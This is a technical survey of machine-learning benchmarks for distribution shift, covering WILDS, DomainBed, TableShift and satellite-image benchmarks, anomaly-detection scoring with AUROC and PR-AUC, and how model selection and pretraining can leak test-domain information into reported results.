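# Benchmarks for generalisation under distribution shift, in supervised learning and in unsupervised anomaly detection

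## What distribution-shift benchmarks measure and how anomaly detectors are scored

A distribution-shift benchmark is a collection of data with a fixed test procedure that measures how well a machine-learning model works on data that differ in a known way from its training data. For example, a model that finds tumours in tissue slides may be trained on slides from a few hospitals and then used in another. A system that detects faults in factory machines from their sound may have to work when a machine runs at a new speed. The usual test in machine learning does not cover such cases, because it splits one data set at random into training and test parts, which then differ only by chance.

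Most distribution-shift benchmarks are for supervised learning, where every training example has a label giving the right answer, such as "tumour" or "no tumour". Few exist for models that learn without labels, and most of these concern anomaly detection, the search for unusual samples such as a failing bearing or a network intrusion.

### How data shift

Here x is an input, such as an image or a sound recording, y is its label, and P(x, y) is the probability that the two occur together. A distribution shift occurs when P(x, y) differs between the training data and the data on which the model is tested or used. Test data are in-distribution (ID) if they come from the training distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) if they come from a shifted one.

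The joint probability splits into factors in two equivalent ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, sort shifts by which of four distributions change and which stay the same. These are P(x), the distribution of inputs; P(y | x), how labels depend on inputs; P(y), the share of each class; and P(x | y), the distribution of inputs within each class.

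In covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y | x) does not. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* illustrates this with a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and is then applied to cartoons. The animals are drawn differently from how they look in photographs, but the correct labels are the same. Concept shift is a change in P(y | x). For example, Americans in different regions use different names for the same soft drink. In a third kind of shift, which much of the literature calls label shift or prior probability shift, the class proportions P(y) change while P(x | y) stays the same, as when a disease becomes more common but its symptoms do not change.

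A change in class shares changes P(y | x) even if P(x | y) stays the same. Suppose that 80% of people with flu cough, as do 10% of people without it. If one person in ten has flu, a coughing person has it with probability 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09), or 47%. If one in a hundred has flu, that probability is only about 7%. This is why, as González and colleagues point out, a model's probabilities need recalibrating after such a shift.

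Real changes often combine more than one kind of shift. González and colleagues give the example of a system that tracks opinion of a politician on Twitter. When Twitter raised its limit from 140 to 280 characters in 2017, the texts grew longer, and opinion could have been changing at the same time for unrelated reasons.

No method can handle every possible shift. If the labels "cat" and "dog" were swapped while the pictures stayed the same, no method could detect the change from unlabelled pictures alone. A benchmark therefore has to be restricted to shifts that a model could in principle handle.

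### What turns a data set into a shift benchmark

Most benchmarks define a shift in terms of domains, which are groups of data collected under the same conditions, such as one hospital, one year or one machine speed. The source domain has ample training data, while the shifted target domain has little or none. A benchmark has to specify which domains are source and which are target, since a random split of the pooled data would put samples from every hospital in both the training and test sets and remove the shift.

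A benchmark then needs two scores. The out-of-distribution (OOD) score comes from the target data and is hard to interpret alone, because 70% accuracy in a new hospital could be a large drop or the best any model could achieve there. The in-distribution (ID) score provides the comparison, and the easiest way to get one is to test on held-back source data. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten labelled data sets with real shifts, argue that the gap between the scores then mixes the effect of the shift with any difference in difficulty between the two test sets. A model trained to find wheat heads in European fields may do worse in North American ones because of the shift, or because the wheat there is denser and its heads are harder for any model to pick out. To separate these causes, one can train one model on source data only and another on both source and target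 data, then test both on the same target test set. This requires plenty of labelled target data, which are often unavailable, so many reference scores still come from held-back source data and their gap from the OOD score must be interpreted cautiously.

Finally, a benchmark specifies which data a training method may use. The baseline in most supervised benchmarks is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which is ordinary training: it minimises the average loss on the pooled training data and ignores domains. Domain generalisation means training a model, usually on several source domains, to work on domains to which it cannot adapt beforehand. Domain adaptation adjusts the model using data from the target domain, often unlabelled. Adjusting it on the test data themselves is called test-time adaptation. Scores for domain generalisation and domain adaptation should not be ranked together, because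 an adapted model has had information that a domain-generalisation model lacks.

Such information can also enter without being declared. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways this can happen. First, very large pretraining datasets may already have included data similar to the target domain. Second, target information can enter through model selection, the choice of hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate, which training itself does not adjust) and of the training checkpoint to report. A researcher who makes that choice using target-domain accuracy has used target labels, even if the model was never trained on target samples.

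### Recognising a shift and working in spite of it

OOD generalisation means answering correctly on shifted inputs. OOD detection means recognising that an input comes from a shifted distribution, so that the system can raise a warning or decline to answer. Despite their similar names, the two tasks can require opposite outputs for the same picture.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, hold that a classifier trained on sharp photographs of dogs should still answer "dog" when shown a blurry one. A detector that flags any departure from the training data would flag the blurry photograph, and because systems commonly withhold their answer on flagged inputs, the correct label would be lost. In their scheme, a detector should flag only images of unknown categories (semantic shift), not images of known categories that look different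 from the training data (covariate shift).

Existing detectors are poor at separating new categories from shifted images of known ones. Zhang and colleagues first asked detectors to tell ordinary photographs of 1,000 known categories in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, from photographs of similar but unknown categories. They then added corrupted and restyled images of the known categories, which a detector should also accept. For the most basic detector in the comparison, the probability of ranking an image of an unknown category above one of a known category fell from 76.0% to 60.8%. Most of the other detectors also lost more than ten points. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) reports that when seven detection algorithms rejected a large part of the new categories, they also rejected many shifted images that the classifier had labelled correctly.

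Researchers disagree about whether a detector should ignore covariate shift. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports that earlier researchers either left covariate-shifted images out of their tests or counted them as OOD. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) argues for detecting covariate shift, using the example of a vision system deployed at night. The categories are familiar, but the system's accuracy will probably drop, and an operator would want to know. Both positions are reasonable for their purposes, but a benchmark has to choose one, because a detector's score depends on whether images like the blurry dog count as OOD.

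### Anomaly detection without labelled anomalies

An anomaly detector gives each sample an anomaly score and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. In unsupervised anomaly detection, the model learns without labelled anomalies, which are often rare or expensive to collect. The training set usually contains only normal samples. In a harder variant, it contains unlabelled samples with some anomalies mixed in, and the method has to rely on the anomalies being few or scattered. By contrast, OOD detection typically starts from training data with labelled categories, as the survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) notes.

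"Unsupervised" describes only the training, since evaluating a detector still requires knowing which test samples are anomalous. *Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shift* (Cao, Zhu and Pang, 2023) defines the training data as normal samples from the source domain and the test data as samples from both the source and target domains, labelled 0 for normal and 1 for anomalous. The detector should give every normal sample a lower score than every anomaly, even when the two come from different domains. For example, a normal recording at a new machine speed has to score below a recording of a fault at the old speed.

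A shifted normal sample is a normal sample from a changed domain, and a good detector should not flag it. *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022) gives an example in which horses are the normal class. A zebra is then an anomaly, whereas a horse of a new breed is still a horse. Neither animal appears in the training set, but the detector must treat them differently, and it has no labelled zebras from which to learn which differences matter. Cao and colleagues therefore class the problem as OOD generalisation, even though the detector's output looks like that of OOD detection.

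Six families of detector recur in the benchmarks:

- A one-class support vector machine (one-class SVM) fits a boundary around the bulk of the training samples and scores a new sample by its position relative to that boundary.
- Deep SVDD, short for deep support vector data description, trains a neural network to map normal samples close to a central point and uses the distance from that point as the score.
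- An isolation forest cuts the data again and again at random values of random features, and gives high scores to samples that end up alone after few cuts.
- The local outlier factor compares how densely the training data lie around a sample with how densely they lie around its nearest neighbours.
- An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress normal samples and rebuild them, and its score is the error of the rebuilt version.
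- Reverse distillation uses two networks, a fixed "teacher" that extracts features from an image and a "student" that learns to rebuild those features for normal images from a compressed version, and the score rises where the two disagree.

All six score some form of unfamiliarity, but none of the descriptions includes a way to tell harmless unfamiliarity from harmful. Distribution shift causes errors because of this gap, and Cao and colleagues describe errors in both directions. When lighting or background changes, a detector that learned the old background as part of normality gives high scores to normal samples. It can also give a low score to an anomaly whose background resembles the training images.

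### Scoring a detector: AUROC

Choosing a threshold is a separate problem from ranking samples well, so most comparisons use a measure that doesn't require one. The most common is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal sample, with ties counting as half.

If a detector gives three normal samples scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and two anomalies scores of 0.4 and 0.9, there are six pairs of one anomaly and one normal sample. The anomaly at 0.9 scores higher than all three normal samples, and the one at 0.4 scores higher than two of them. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 83%.

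The area under the curve gives the same result. The curve plots the share of anomalies caught against the share of normal samples flagged as the threshold falls. At 0.9, the detector catches one of the two anomalies, so the curve rises to 1/2. At 0.6, it flags one of the three normal samples, so the curve moves right by 1/3 at height 1/2. At 0.4, it catches the second anomaly, so the curve rises to 1 and stays there for the remaining 2/3. The area is 1/3 × 1/2 + 2/3 × 1 = 5/6.

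A detector that assigns scores at random gets 50%. A value well below that, on enough samples, means that the scores are related to the labels but in the wrong direction, so normal samples tend to score higher than anomalies. Distribution shift can cause this. If the three normal scores above rise by 0.4 in a new domain, to 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0, and the anomaly scores stay the same, the anomaly at 0.4 loses all three comparisons and the one at 0.9 wins two. The detector then gets 2/6, or 33%.

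Zhang and colleagues report such a value for RankFeat, an OOD detector. It averages 38.2% over three training runs on a 200-category version of ImageNet, with unknown categories that most other detectors identify easily. It reaches 75.9% on the corresponding test for CIFAR-10, whose images are much smaller. Reversing the scores would turn 38% into 62%, but only someone with labelled anomalies could know that reversal was needed, and the same change would reduce the CIFAR-10 result to 24%.

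AUROC also stays the same when a shift moves every score by the same amount. If all five scores in the example rise by 0.4, their order doesn't change and the AUROC in the new domain is still 83%, but an alarm threshold from the old domain would now be far too low.

### Scoring a detector: PR-AUC

Two data sets of the same quality can differ in prevalence, the share of samples that are anomalies. AUROC does not depend on prevalence, because it compares one anomaly with one normal sample, however many there are of each. PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, does depend on it. Recall is the share of anomalies caught, and precision is the share of alarms that are anomalies.

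In the five-sample example, the threshold that catches one anomaly raises no false alarms, so precision is 1 at a recall of 1/2. The threshold that catches both raises one false alarm, so precision falls to 2/3. Averaging precision over the two anomalies, a common way to compute PR-AUC, gives 5/6, or 83%. If each normal sample appears ten times instead of once, the detector and its AUROC stay the same, but catching both anomalies now produces ten false alarms. Precision at that threshold drops to 2/12, and PR-AUC falls to 58%.

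The general relation follows from counting alarms. With prevalence π, a share TPR of anomalies caught and a share FPR of normal samples flagged,

precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

A detector that catches 80% of anomalies and flags 5% of normal samples has a precision of 94% when half the data are anomalous and 14% when 1% are. Random scores give equal TPR and FPR, so the formula reduces to the prevalence π, which is the chance level of PR-AUC. The chance level was 2/5 in the small example and is 2/32 after the copying.

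This sensitivity is useful to an operator who has to deal with the false alarms, but it is awkward in a shift benchmark, where the share of anomalies may change between domains. If PR-AUC falls from one year to another, the detector may have got worse or the later year may just have fewer anomalies, and telling which requires knowing the prevalence in each year. PR-AUC also depends on which class it is computed for. In a data set with 5% anomalies, the chance level for the normal class is 95%, so a score of 96% is barely better than chance. The same score for the anomalies would be excellent, because their chance level is 5%.

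## WILDS: ten labelled data sets with real shifts

Koh and colleagues released WILDS in 2020 and published it in 2021. Most shift benchmarks at the time used artificial changes, such as recoloured handwritten digits, or combined very different sources, such as cartoons for training and photographs for testing. These changes are easy to control, but a model that handles them may still fail under a real shift. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) reports that techniques effective against synthetic image perturbations brought little or no consistent improvement on shifts in real data.

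WILDS contains ten labelled data sets from applications where a model has to work in new places, at later times or for different people. Koh and colleagues chose the domains and metric for each data set with specialists in the application. Every sample has a domain label, such as the camera that took a photograph, and training methods may use these labels. The benchmark also fixes the training, validation and test sets so researchers can compare their scores.

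### Unseen domains and changed subpopulations

Koh and colleagues describe the data as a mixture of domains. If P_d is the distribution of samples in domain d, then

P_train = Σ q_d(train) · P_d and P_test = Σ q_d(test) · P_d

where the sums run over all domains and q_d is the share of samples that come from domain d.

In five of the data sets, none of the test domains appear in the training data. For example, a model trains on slides from three hospitals and is tested on slides from another. For these data sets, the metric is usually an average over the test data.

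In a subpopulation shift, every test domain also occurs in the training data, but in a different proportion. The model should do well on all domains, including small ones, so the metric is its score on the worst domain. The clearest case in WILDS is a collection of online comments, where the domains are the demographic groups that a comment mentions. A toxicity classifier may learn to associate mentions of a group with toxicity and then label harmless comments about that group as toxic.

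The other four data sets combine both kinds of shift. In one of them, a set of satellite images, accuracy differed between world regions only when the test images also came from later years.

The table gives the scores that Koh and colleagues reported in 2021 for models trained with ERM. All are percentages except the correlation for wealth, and higher is better.

| Data set and task | Domains | Metric | Source of the ID score | ID | OOD |
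|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam: animal species in a photograph | Cameras | Macro F1 | Held-back source data | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Camelyon17: tumour in a piece of tissue | Hospitals | Accuracy | Held-back source data | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| RxRx1: genetic treatment of cells | Experimental batches | Accuracy | Training on source and target | 39.8 | 29.9 |
| OGB-MolPCBA: biological activity of a molecule | Families of similar molecules | Average precision | Random split | 34.4 | 27.2 |
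| GlobalWheat: position of wheat heads | Places and times | Accuracy, averaged over domains | Training on source and target | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| CivilComments: toxicity of a comment | Groups mentioned | Worst-group accuracy | Average over all comments | 92.2 | 56.0 |
| FMoW: land use in a satellite image | Years and regions | Worst-region accuracy | Training on source and target | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| PovertyMap: wealth of an area | Countries, urban or rural | Lower of urban and rural correlation | Training on source and target | 0.60 | 0.45 |
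| Amazon: star rating of a review | Reviewers | Accuracy at the 10th percentile of reviewers | Average over reviews | 71.9 | 53.8 |
| Py150: next item in program code | Code repositories | Accuracy on method and class names | Held-back source data | 75.4 | 67.9 |

### Selecting data sets by performance drop

Koh and colleagues included a data set only if its shift made standard models perform much worse. The task also had to reflect a real application, and the training data had to let methods learn to handle the shift, usually by covering many labelled domains.

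Several candidates failed the first test. On BDD100K, a collection of driving scenes, models that had to list the kinds of object in each scene showed no substantial drop in performance across drivers, weather, times or places. Other researchers had found drops on the same images in harder tasks, such as locating each object, so the result depends on the task as well as the shift. Many shifts in product and business reviews also had only modest effects, including shifts across time and product category on Amazon and across time and users on Yelp.

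A large difference in accuracy between groups was not enough for inclusion in WILDS either. Koh and colleagues examined records of pedestrians whom the New York police had stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon. Models predicted much less accurately for some racial groups and locations than for others, but training a model specifically on the worst-served groups did not help. The data for those groups seemed to be noisier, possibly because of biased policing, so the shift was not the cause. In a genomics data set about where proteins bind to DNA, performance did fall on new cell types, but Koh and colleagues could not train a single model that worked on all cell types, even with training data from all of them. This was partly why they left that data set out too.

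This selection makes WILDS useful for comparing methods, since a method can only recover performance that was lost to a shift. It also means that the gaps in the table are not typical of real shifts. Estimating how often a change of place or time harms a model would require counting the harmless cases as well.

### The wildlife cameras

The wildlife data set contains 203,029 photographs from 323 cameras triggered by heat or motion. Each photograph is labelled with one of 182 classes, and about a third are labelled "empty". The cameras differ in lighting, angle, vegetation and the animals that walk past them. A model can therefore learn to associate a background with a species, an association that fails at a new camera.

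Koh and colleagues assigned the cameras at random, with 243 for training, 32 for validation and 48 for testing. To get an ID score, they held back photographs that the 243 training cameras had taken on other days. They also put all photographs from a burst in the same split, which prevents nearly identical pictures from appearing in both the training and test data. The same model scored a macro F1 of 47.0% on the held-back photographs and 31.0% on photographs from the 48 new cameras.

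F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall for one class, and macro F1 is the plain average over classes, so a rare species counts as much as a common one. Suppose a test set has 98 photographs of deer and two of leopards, and a model labels them all as deer. Its accuracy is 98%, but its F1 is 99% for deer and 0% for leopards, which gives a macro F1 of about 49%. Koh and colleagues chose macro F1 because endangered species are rare and often the ones ecologists most need to monitor.

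The size of the gap depends heavily on the measure. The same models' average accuracy fell only from 75.7% to 71.6%, a drop of 4.1 points, compared with 16 points in macro F1. The choice of cameras matters too. On the 32 validation cameras, which the models had also not seen in training, macro F1 was 37.4% and accuracy 62.7%. These cameras were therefore easier than the 48 test cameras by macro F1 but harder by accuracy. Koh and colleagues attribute this partly to the mix of classes, since the validation cameras produced fewer empty photographs.

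### How the ID reference changes the gap

The ID score for the wildlife cameras comes from source data, so the two test sets may differ in difficulty. This is less of a concern because the cameras were assigned at random, and with hundreds of them neither group should be systematically harder. Koh and colleagues still recommend checking the gap by training on some of the test cameras, because individual cameras vary so much.

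The problem is more serious for the tumour data, which come from only five hospitals. Koh and colleagues picked the test hospital because its slides looked the most different from the others. Accuracy was 93.2% on held-back data from the training hospitals and 70.3% on the test hospital, a gap of 22.9 points. They then moved one of the test hospital's ten slides into the training set and tested on the remaining nine. Accuracy was 82.9%, compared with 71.0% on the same nine slides without the extra training slide. Measured this way, the gap was 11.9 points, about half as large.

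The true effect of the shift probably lies between these two figures. The larger one includes any difference in difficulty between the hospitals. The smaller one is likely to be too low, because a model can learn little about the new hospital's slides from a single example. Both are uncertain, because test accuracy varied widely when Koh and colleagues repeated the training with different random seeds.

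Model selection has an effect of similar size. Koh and colleagues normally chose hyperparameters and checkpoints using data from a fourth hospital, separate from the training and test hospitals. When they used held-out data from the training hospitals instead, the ID score rose to 98.7% and the OOD score fell to 65.8%, which widened the gap from 22.9 to 32.9 points. On DomainBed, another benchmark, selection on source data had worked better.

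For the Amazon reviews, the reference is the average accuracy over all reviews, so the gap of 18.1 points is the difference between that average and the accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile. Koh and colleagues found that accuracy at the 10th percentile was similar whether or not the reviewers were new, so most of this gap would exist without any new reviewers. The gap is a real weakness of the model, but a different one from the drop in accuracy at a new hospital.

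### What robust training gained

Koh and colleagues compared ERM with three methods that use the domain labels. CORAL penalises internal features whose means and covariances differ between domains. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) penalises features that would need a different final classifier in each domain. Group DRO minimises the loss on the worst domain instead of the average loss.

These methods mostly failed to improve on ERM. On the wildlife cameras, CORAL scored 32.8% against 31.0% for ERM, but Group DRO scored 23.9% and IRM 15.1%. On the tumour data, all three did worse than ERM. They did better on the online comments, where Group DRO raised the accuracy for the worst group from 56.0% to 70.0%, still far below the average of 92.2%. CORAL and IRM also beat ERM there, but Koh and colleagues attribute those gains to how their code sampled the training data, which gave small groups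 more weight.

The comparison may have somewhat favoured ERM. Koh and colleagues generally tuned settings such as the learning rate for ERM and reused them for the other methods, adjusting at most the penalty weight. They also point out that CORAL was designed for domain adaptation, and here it had no unlabelled target data.

### WILDS 2.0: adding unlabelled data

*Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) added 14.5 million unlabelled samples to eight of the ten data sets and left the labelled data and the metrics unchanged. Unlabelled samples are often easy to get. Hospitals, for example, accumulate tissue slides in their daily work, but labelling them takes hours of a pathologist's time. The two data sets without added samples were program code, where the next item in the code is itself the label, and images of treated cells, for which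 unlabelled data are not usually available.

The source of the new samples varies by application. The tumour samples include slides from the test hospital, so a method can adapt to that hospital. The wildlife samples are 819,120 photographs from 3,215 additional cameras, none of which are in the test set.

Sagawa and colleagues tested several ways to use these samples. Some methods, including CORAL, are designed to make features similar across domains. In self-training, a model predicts labels for the unlabelled samples and then trains on those labels. Noisy Student does this in rounds, fully training each model before it labels data for the next. Other methods first learn general features from the unlabelled data and then train on the labelled examples. SwAV, for example, learns these features by grouping similar images.

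Clear gains over ERM appeared on only two of the eight data sets. On the tumour data, ERM now reached 82.0%, because Sagawa and colleagues had added random colour changes and other distortions to the training images. Noisy Student raised this to 86.7% and SwAV to 91.4%, but the four other methods did worse than ERM, three of them by more than ten points. On land use, Noisy Student improved worst-region accuracy from 34.8% to 37.8%, and SwAV reached 36.3%. On wealth prediction, every method did worse than ERM.

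Faulty code is an unlikely explanation. Sagawa and colleagues ran the same implementations on an older test, where a model trained on photographs has to recognise sketches, and all except CORAL beat ERM. A likelier explanation is that the successful methods depend heavily on distorting images in ways that leave the label unchanged. Researchers have good distortions for ordinary photographs but not for text or molecules.

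Sagawa and colleagues also measured how much labels for the additional samples would have helped. They had these labels for the wildlife photographs, and ordinary ERM trained with them reached a macro F1 of 44.0% on the test cameras. ERM without the additional photographs reached 32.2%, and the best method that used them unlabelled reached 32.1%. The additional photographs therefore contained a lot of useful information that none of the methods could extract without labels. The corresponding figure for land use, 58.7%, is harder to interpret because the additional labels came from the target domains.

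WILDS 2.0 is still a benchmark for supervised learning. The word "unsupervised" in its title refers only to the additional data. Every model learns its task from the original labelled examples and predicts a species, a diagnosis or a star rating. Even SwAV, which begins without labels, is later trained on labelled source data, a step that an anomaly detector trained only on normal samples does not have.

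### Later benchmarks for time, tables and satellite images

*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) applied the same approach to gradual change over time. Its five data sets include American yearbook portraits from 1930 to 2013, hospital records and news headlines. In the main test, a model trains on all data up to a cutoff date and is scored on later data. For the portraits, where the task is to predict the student's gender, the cutoff is 1970. A second test simulates a regularly updated system and scores each version on the next few periods.

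Like Koh and colleagues, Yao and colleagues selected data sets with substantial drops in performance. Performance fell by 20% on average from the training period to the later one, and none of the 13 training methods eliminated the drop. They measured the ID score on held-back data from the earlier years, so part of the drop may be due to the later data being harder.

In *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) assembled 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks on tables of structured records, such as survey answers or medical measurements. This kind of data had received little attention before. One task is to predict whether a patient has diabetes, with race as the domain, and another is to predict whether a student will answer the next question correctly, with schools as domains. They also selected tasks with a gap, but required only that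 it be statistically significant. The gaps of well-tuned standard models range from 1.25 points for predicting income in a new region to 34.49 points for predicting students' answers in new schools.

The main finding from a comparison of 19 methods is that ID and OOD accuracy rise together roughly linearly, with a correlation of 0.81. No method consistently beat the standard ones. Because of this correlation, a model with a high OOD score may just be more accurate everywhere and lose as much accuracy under the shift as its competitors. For this reason, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* recommends that measures of robustness account for a model's ID accuracy.

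Gardner and colleagues also found larger gaps where the class shares changed more. ID accuracy and the change in class shares together explained 99% of the variation in OOD accuracy. For example, if 90% of people in the source domain and 60% in the target domain do not have a disease, a model that always answers "no" falls from 90% to 60% accuracy.

Several of the most recent benchmarks use satellite images, a field where many researchers now start from foundation models, which are large models pretrained on broad collections of data. *REOBench* (2025) tested such models on six tasks with twelve kinds of image perturbation and found that performance dropped noticeably. *MMEarth-Bench* (Gordon, Belongie and colleagues, 2026) introduced five environmental tasks with data from around the world and separate ID and OOD test sets. In *Analysing Satellite Imagery Classification Under Spatial Domain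 Shift Across Geographic Regions*, Al-Emadi, Yang and Ofli (2026) again found recent domain-generalisation methods weak. Ordinary ERM starting from CLIP, a foundation model trained on images and their captions, did better than the most advanced of them. In 2021, Sagawa and colleagues had found that many models with pretrained weights still generalised poorly on WILDS.

However, better pretraining does not necessarily make a model less sensitive to shift. *EarthShift* (Doerksen and Kerner, May 2026) compared eight foundation models for satellite images on 11 tasks. Each task pairs an ID data set with an OOD one, and the pairs cover five types of shift, including new places, periods and sensors. The models did around 20% worse on the OOD data regardless of their architecture, size or training strategy. They were also about as robust as general image models and models trained only on labelled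 data, so pretraining on satellite images gave no clear advantage in robustness. Pairing separate data sets makes the tests realistic, but the two sets may also differ in unintended ways. For example, a drop in performance between images from two sensors could also reflect differences in the places photographed or in how annotators assigned the labels.

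## DomainBed: how model selection changes the results

For the tumour data in WILDS, the gap between ID and OOD accuracy was 22.9 or 32.9 points, depending on which hospitals supplied the data for choosing a model. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) built the DomainBed benchmark, described in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, to study this choice. They had noticed that some researchers did not say how they had chosen their hyperparameters and so might have used the test data. If they had, a reported gain might come from tuning rather than from the new method. DomainBed runs all methods under the same conditions and reports every result under three selection rules.

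### Seven data sets and nine algorithms

DomainBed contains seven image-classification data sets. In PACS, the domains are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. Office-Home and DomainNet also vary the style of the pictures. VLCS combines photographs from four older collections, and Terra Incognita contains wildlife photographs from several camera locations. The other two data sets are artificial. Rotated MNIST rotates handwritten digits by up to 75 degrees, and Colored MNIST colours them so that the link between colour and label differs between domains. Colored MNIST is therefore the one clear case of concept shift. In the other six, the domain changes the images but probably not which label is correct for a given image.

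The nine algorithms are ERM and eight specialised methods, including Group DRO, IRM and CORAL, which Koh and colleagues also tested on WILDS. MMD, DANN and C-DANN, like CORAL, make features similar across domains. Mixup trains on blends of examples from different domains, and MLDG simulates new domains by setting aside some training domains during training.

For each data set, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out every domain in turn for testing and trained on the rest. They tried 20 random hyperparameter settings for each algorithm and test domain. Because a method can score best through a lucky search, they ran the whole study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in total.

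### Three ways to choose a model

Suppose that the sketches in PACS are the test domain and a researcher has to choose among 20 hyperparameter settings.

With **training-domain validation**, the researcher holds back 20% of the photographs, paintings and cartoons, pools these images, and picks the model that is most accurate on them. The choice uses no information about the sketches. However, the rule assumes that the test domain resembles the training domains, so it can favour a model that relies on a shortcut found only in the latter.

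**Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation** imitates the shift to a new domain. For each setting, the researcher trains one model without photographs, one without paintings and one without cartoons, and tests each on the domain it was trained without. The setting with the best average accuracy is then used to train a final model on all three domains. This rule also uses no sketches. It assumes that training and test domains are random draws from one larger population of domains, which is doubtful for four hand-picked styles. It also takes a lot of computation, since 20 settings require training 60 models before the final one.

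**Test-domain validation**, also called oracle selection, picks the model that is most accurate on labelled sketches. Because this selection uses target labels, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider it a valid benchmarking method and report it only with restrictions. They allow each algorithm 20 checks of its test-domain accuracy, one per setting. They also train every model for the same number of steps, so the researcher cannot use the sketches to pick a checkpoint. The score can be too high because the selection uses target labels, or too low because the search covers only 20 settings.

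Information about the test domain can leak even when a researcher follows one of the first two rules. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* that researchers choose the range of hyperparameters to search, and may have narrowed it using results from the test domain.

### ERM against the specialised methods

The table shows accuracy on the test domains in percent. The first three columns of figures are averages over all seven data sets.

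| Selection rule | ERM | Best other method | Worst other method | ERM on Colored MNIST | IRM on Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0 | 67.2 (CORAL) | 65.5 (Group DRO) | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8 | 64.7 (MMD) | 61.1 (C-DANN) | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Test-domain validation | 68.9 | 69.4 (MMD) | 68.2 (DANN) | 58.5 | 70.2 |

No method beat ERM by a full point on average under any selection rule, but changing the rule moved ERM's average by up to 5.1 points. Comparing methods under different rules can therefore easily produce an apparent gain. For example, IRM averages 69.2% with test-domain validation, 2.2 points above ERM's 67.0% with training-domain validation. When both use the same rule, IRM is 0.3 points ahead with test-domain validation and about one point behind with either of the others.

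Much of this sensitivity comes from Colored MNIST, which alone accounts for 2.5 of the 3.2 points that ERM loses between training-domain validation and leave-one-domain-out. Without it, IRM would be 1.8 points behind ERM even with test-domain validation. A likely explanation is that colour helps a model on the training domains, so validation data from those domains favour models that use it. A model that ignores colour does better on the test domain, but detecting this requires labels from that domain. On Office-Home and DomainNet, by contrast, ERM's accuracy varied by less than one point across the three rules.

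On four of the data sets, ERM also beat the best results that other researchers had published. On PACS it reached 85.7%, against a previous best of 84.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz credit a larger network, strong random distortions of the training images and careful tuning, and they note that rival methods might gain from the same techniques.

Their result covers eight methods from 2020 and earlier, and at least one later method, SWAD, does better. SWAD looks for solutions where small changes to the network's weights barely affect the loss. In a comparison of ten methods on five data sets, Yu and colleagues list SWAD at 72.9% and ERM at 69.6%.

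### Leakage through pretrained weights

Except on its two data sets of digits, DomainBed starts networks from weights pretrained on labelled ImageNet photographs. Yu and colleagues object that some test domains consist of similar photographs, so a high score may depend little on what the network learned from the training domains. To check this, they trained with ERM in two ways: fine-tuning, which adjusts the whole network, and linear probing, which adjusts only the last layer and so depends more on the pretrained features. With enough training data, fine-tuning would normally score higher, but on Office-Home it scored 65.5% and linear probing scored 67.9%. On the PACS sketches, which look very different from ImageNet photographs, fine-tuning scored 77.1% and linear probing scored 45.9%.

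Linear probing lost its advantage with self-supervised weights, which come from pretraining on unlabelled images. With these weights, linear probing reached 43.4% on Office-Home and fine-tuning reached 57.3%. Yu and colleagues recommend comparing methods using self-supervised weights or no pretraining at all. One set of self-supervised weights changed the ranking of the ten methods. Fishr fell from third to eighth and RSC rose from seventh to second, while SWAD stayed first.

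These results could have explanations other than leakage. Yu and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis showing that fine-tuning can distort good pretrained features, which would also let linear probing outperform fine-tuning under a strong shift. The self-supervised features may also be less suited to a linear classifier. The best evidence for leakage is that linear probing generally did better relative to fine-tuning on test domains that looked more like ImageNet.

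Yu and colleagues also measured how much accuracy improves when researchers select models on the test domain instead of on training-domain data. On two groups of domains from NICO++, a data set of objects against different backgrounds, the gains were 1.26 and 0.49 points. The gains shrank to 0.72 and 0.10 points when the same hyperparameters had to be used for three test domains. Yu and colleagues therefore recommend testing each model on several domains.

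Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz addressed part of the objection to pretraining in 2020. They argued that benchmark rules should be realistic, and that banning modern techniques makes experiments cheaper but less like real use. Yu and colleagues accept that anyone who wants the best performance should use the strongest pretrained weights available. Strong pretraining is appropriate for testing how well a complete system works in a new domain, but it makes it harder to tell how much a training method helped the model learn from the source domains.

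### Are the usual domains still new to CLIP?

The problem is greater for CLIP, the model trained on images and captions from the web, because its training data may cover most of the styles in the usual benchmarks. In *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured how much the domains in standard benchmarks differ and found that those within a benchmark are similar. CLIP also classifies these images accurately without training on the task. They conclude that the benchmarks are too easy for large models, possibly because the pretraining set contained similar data.

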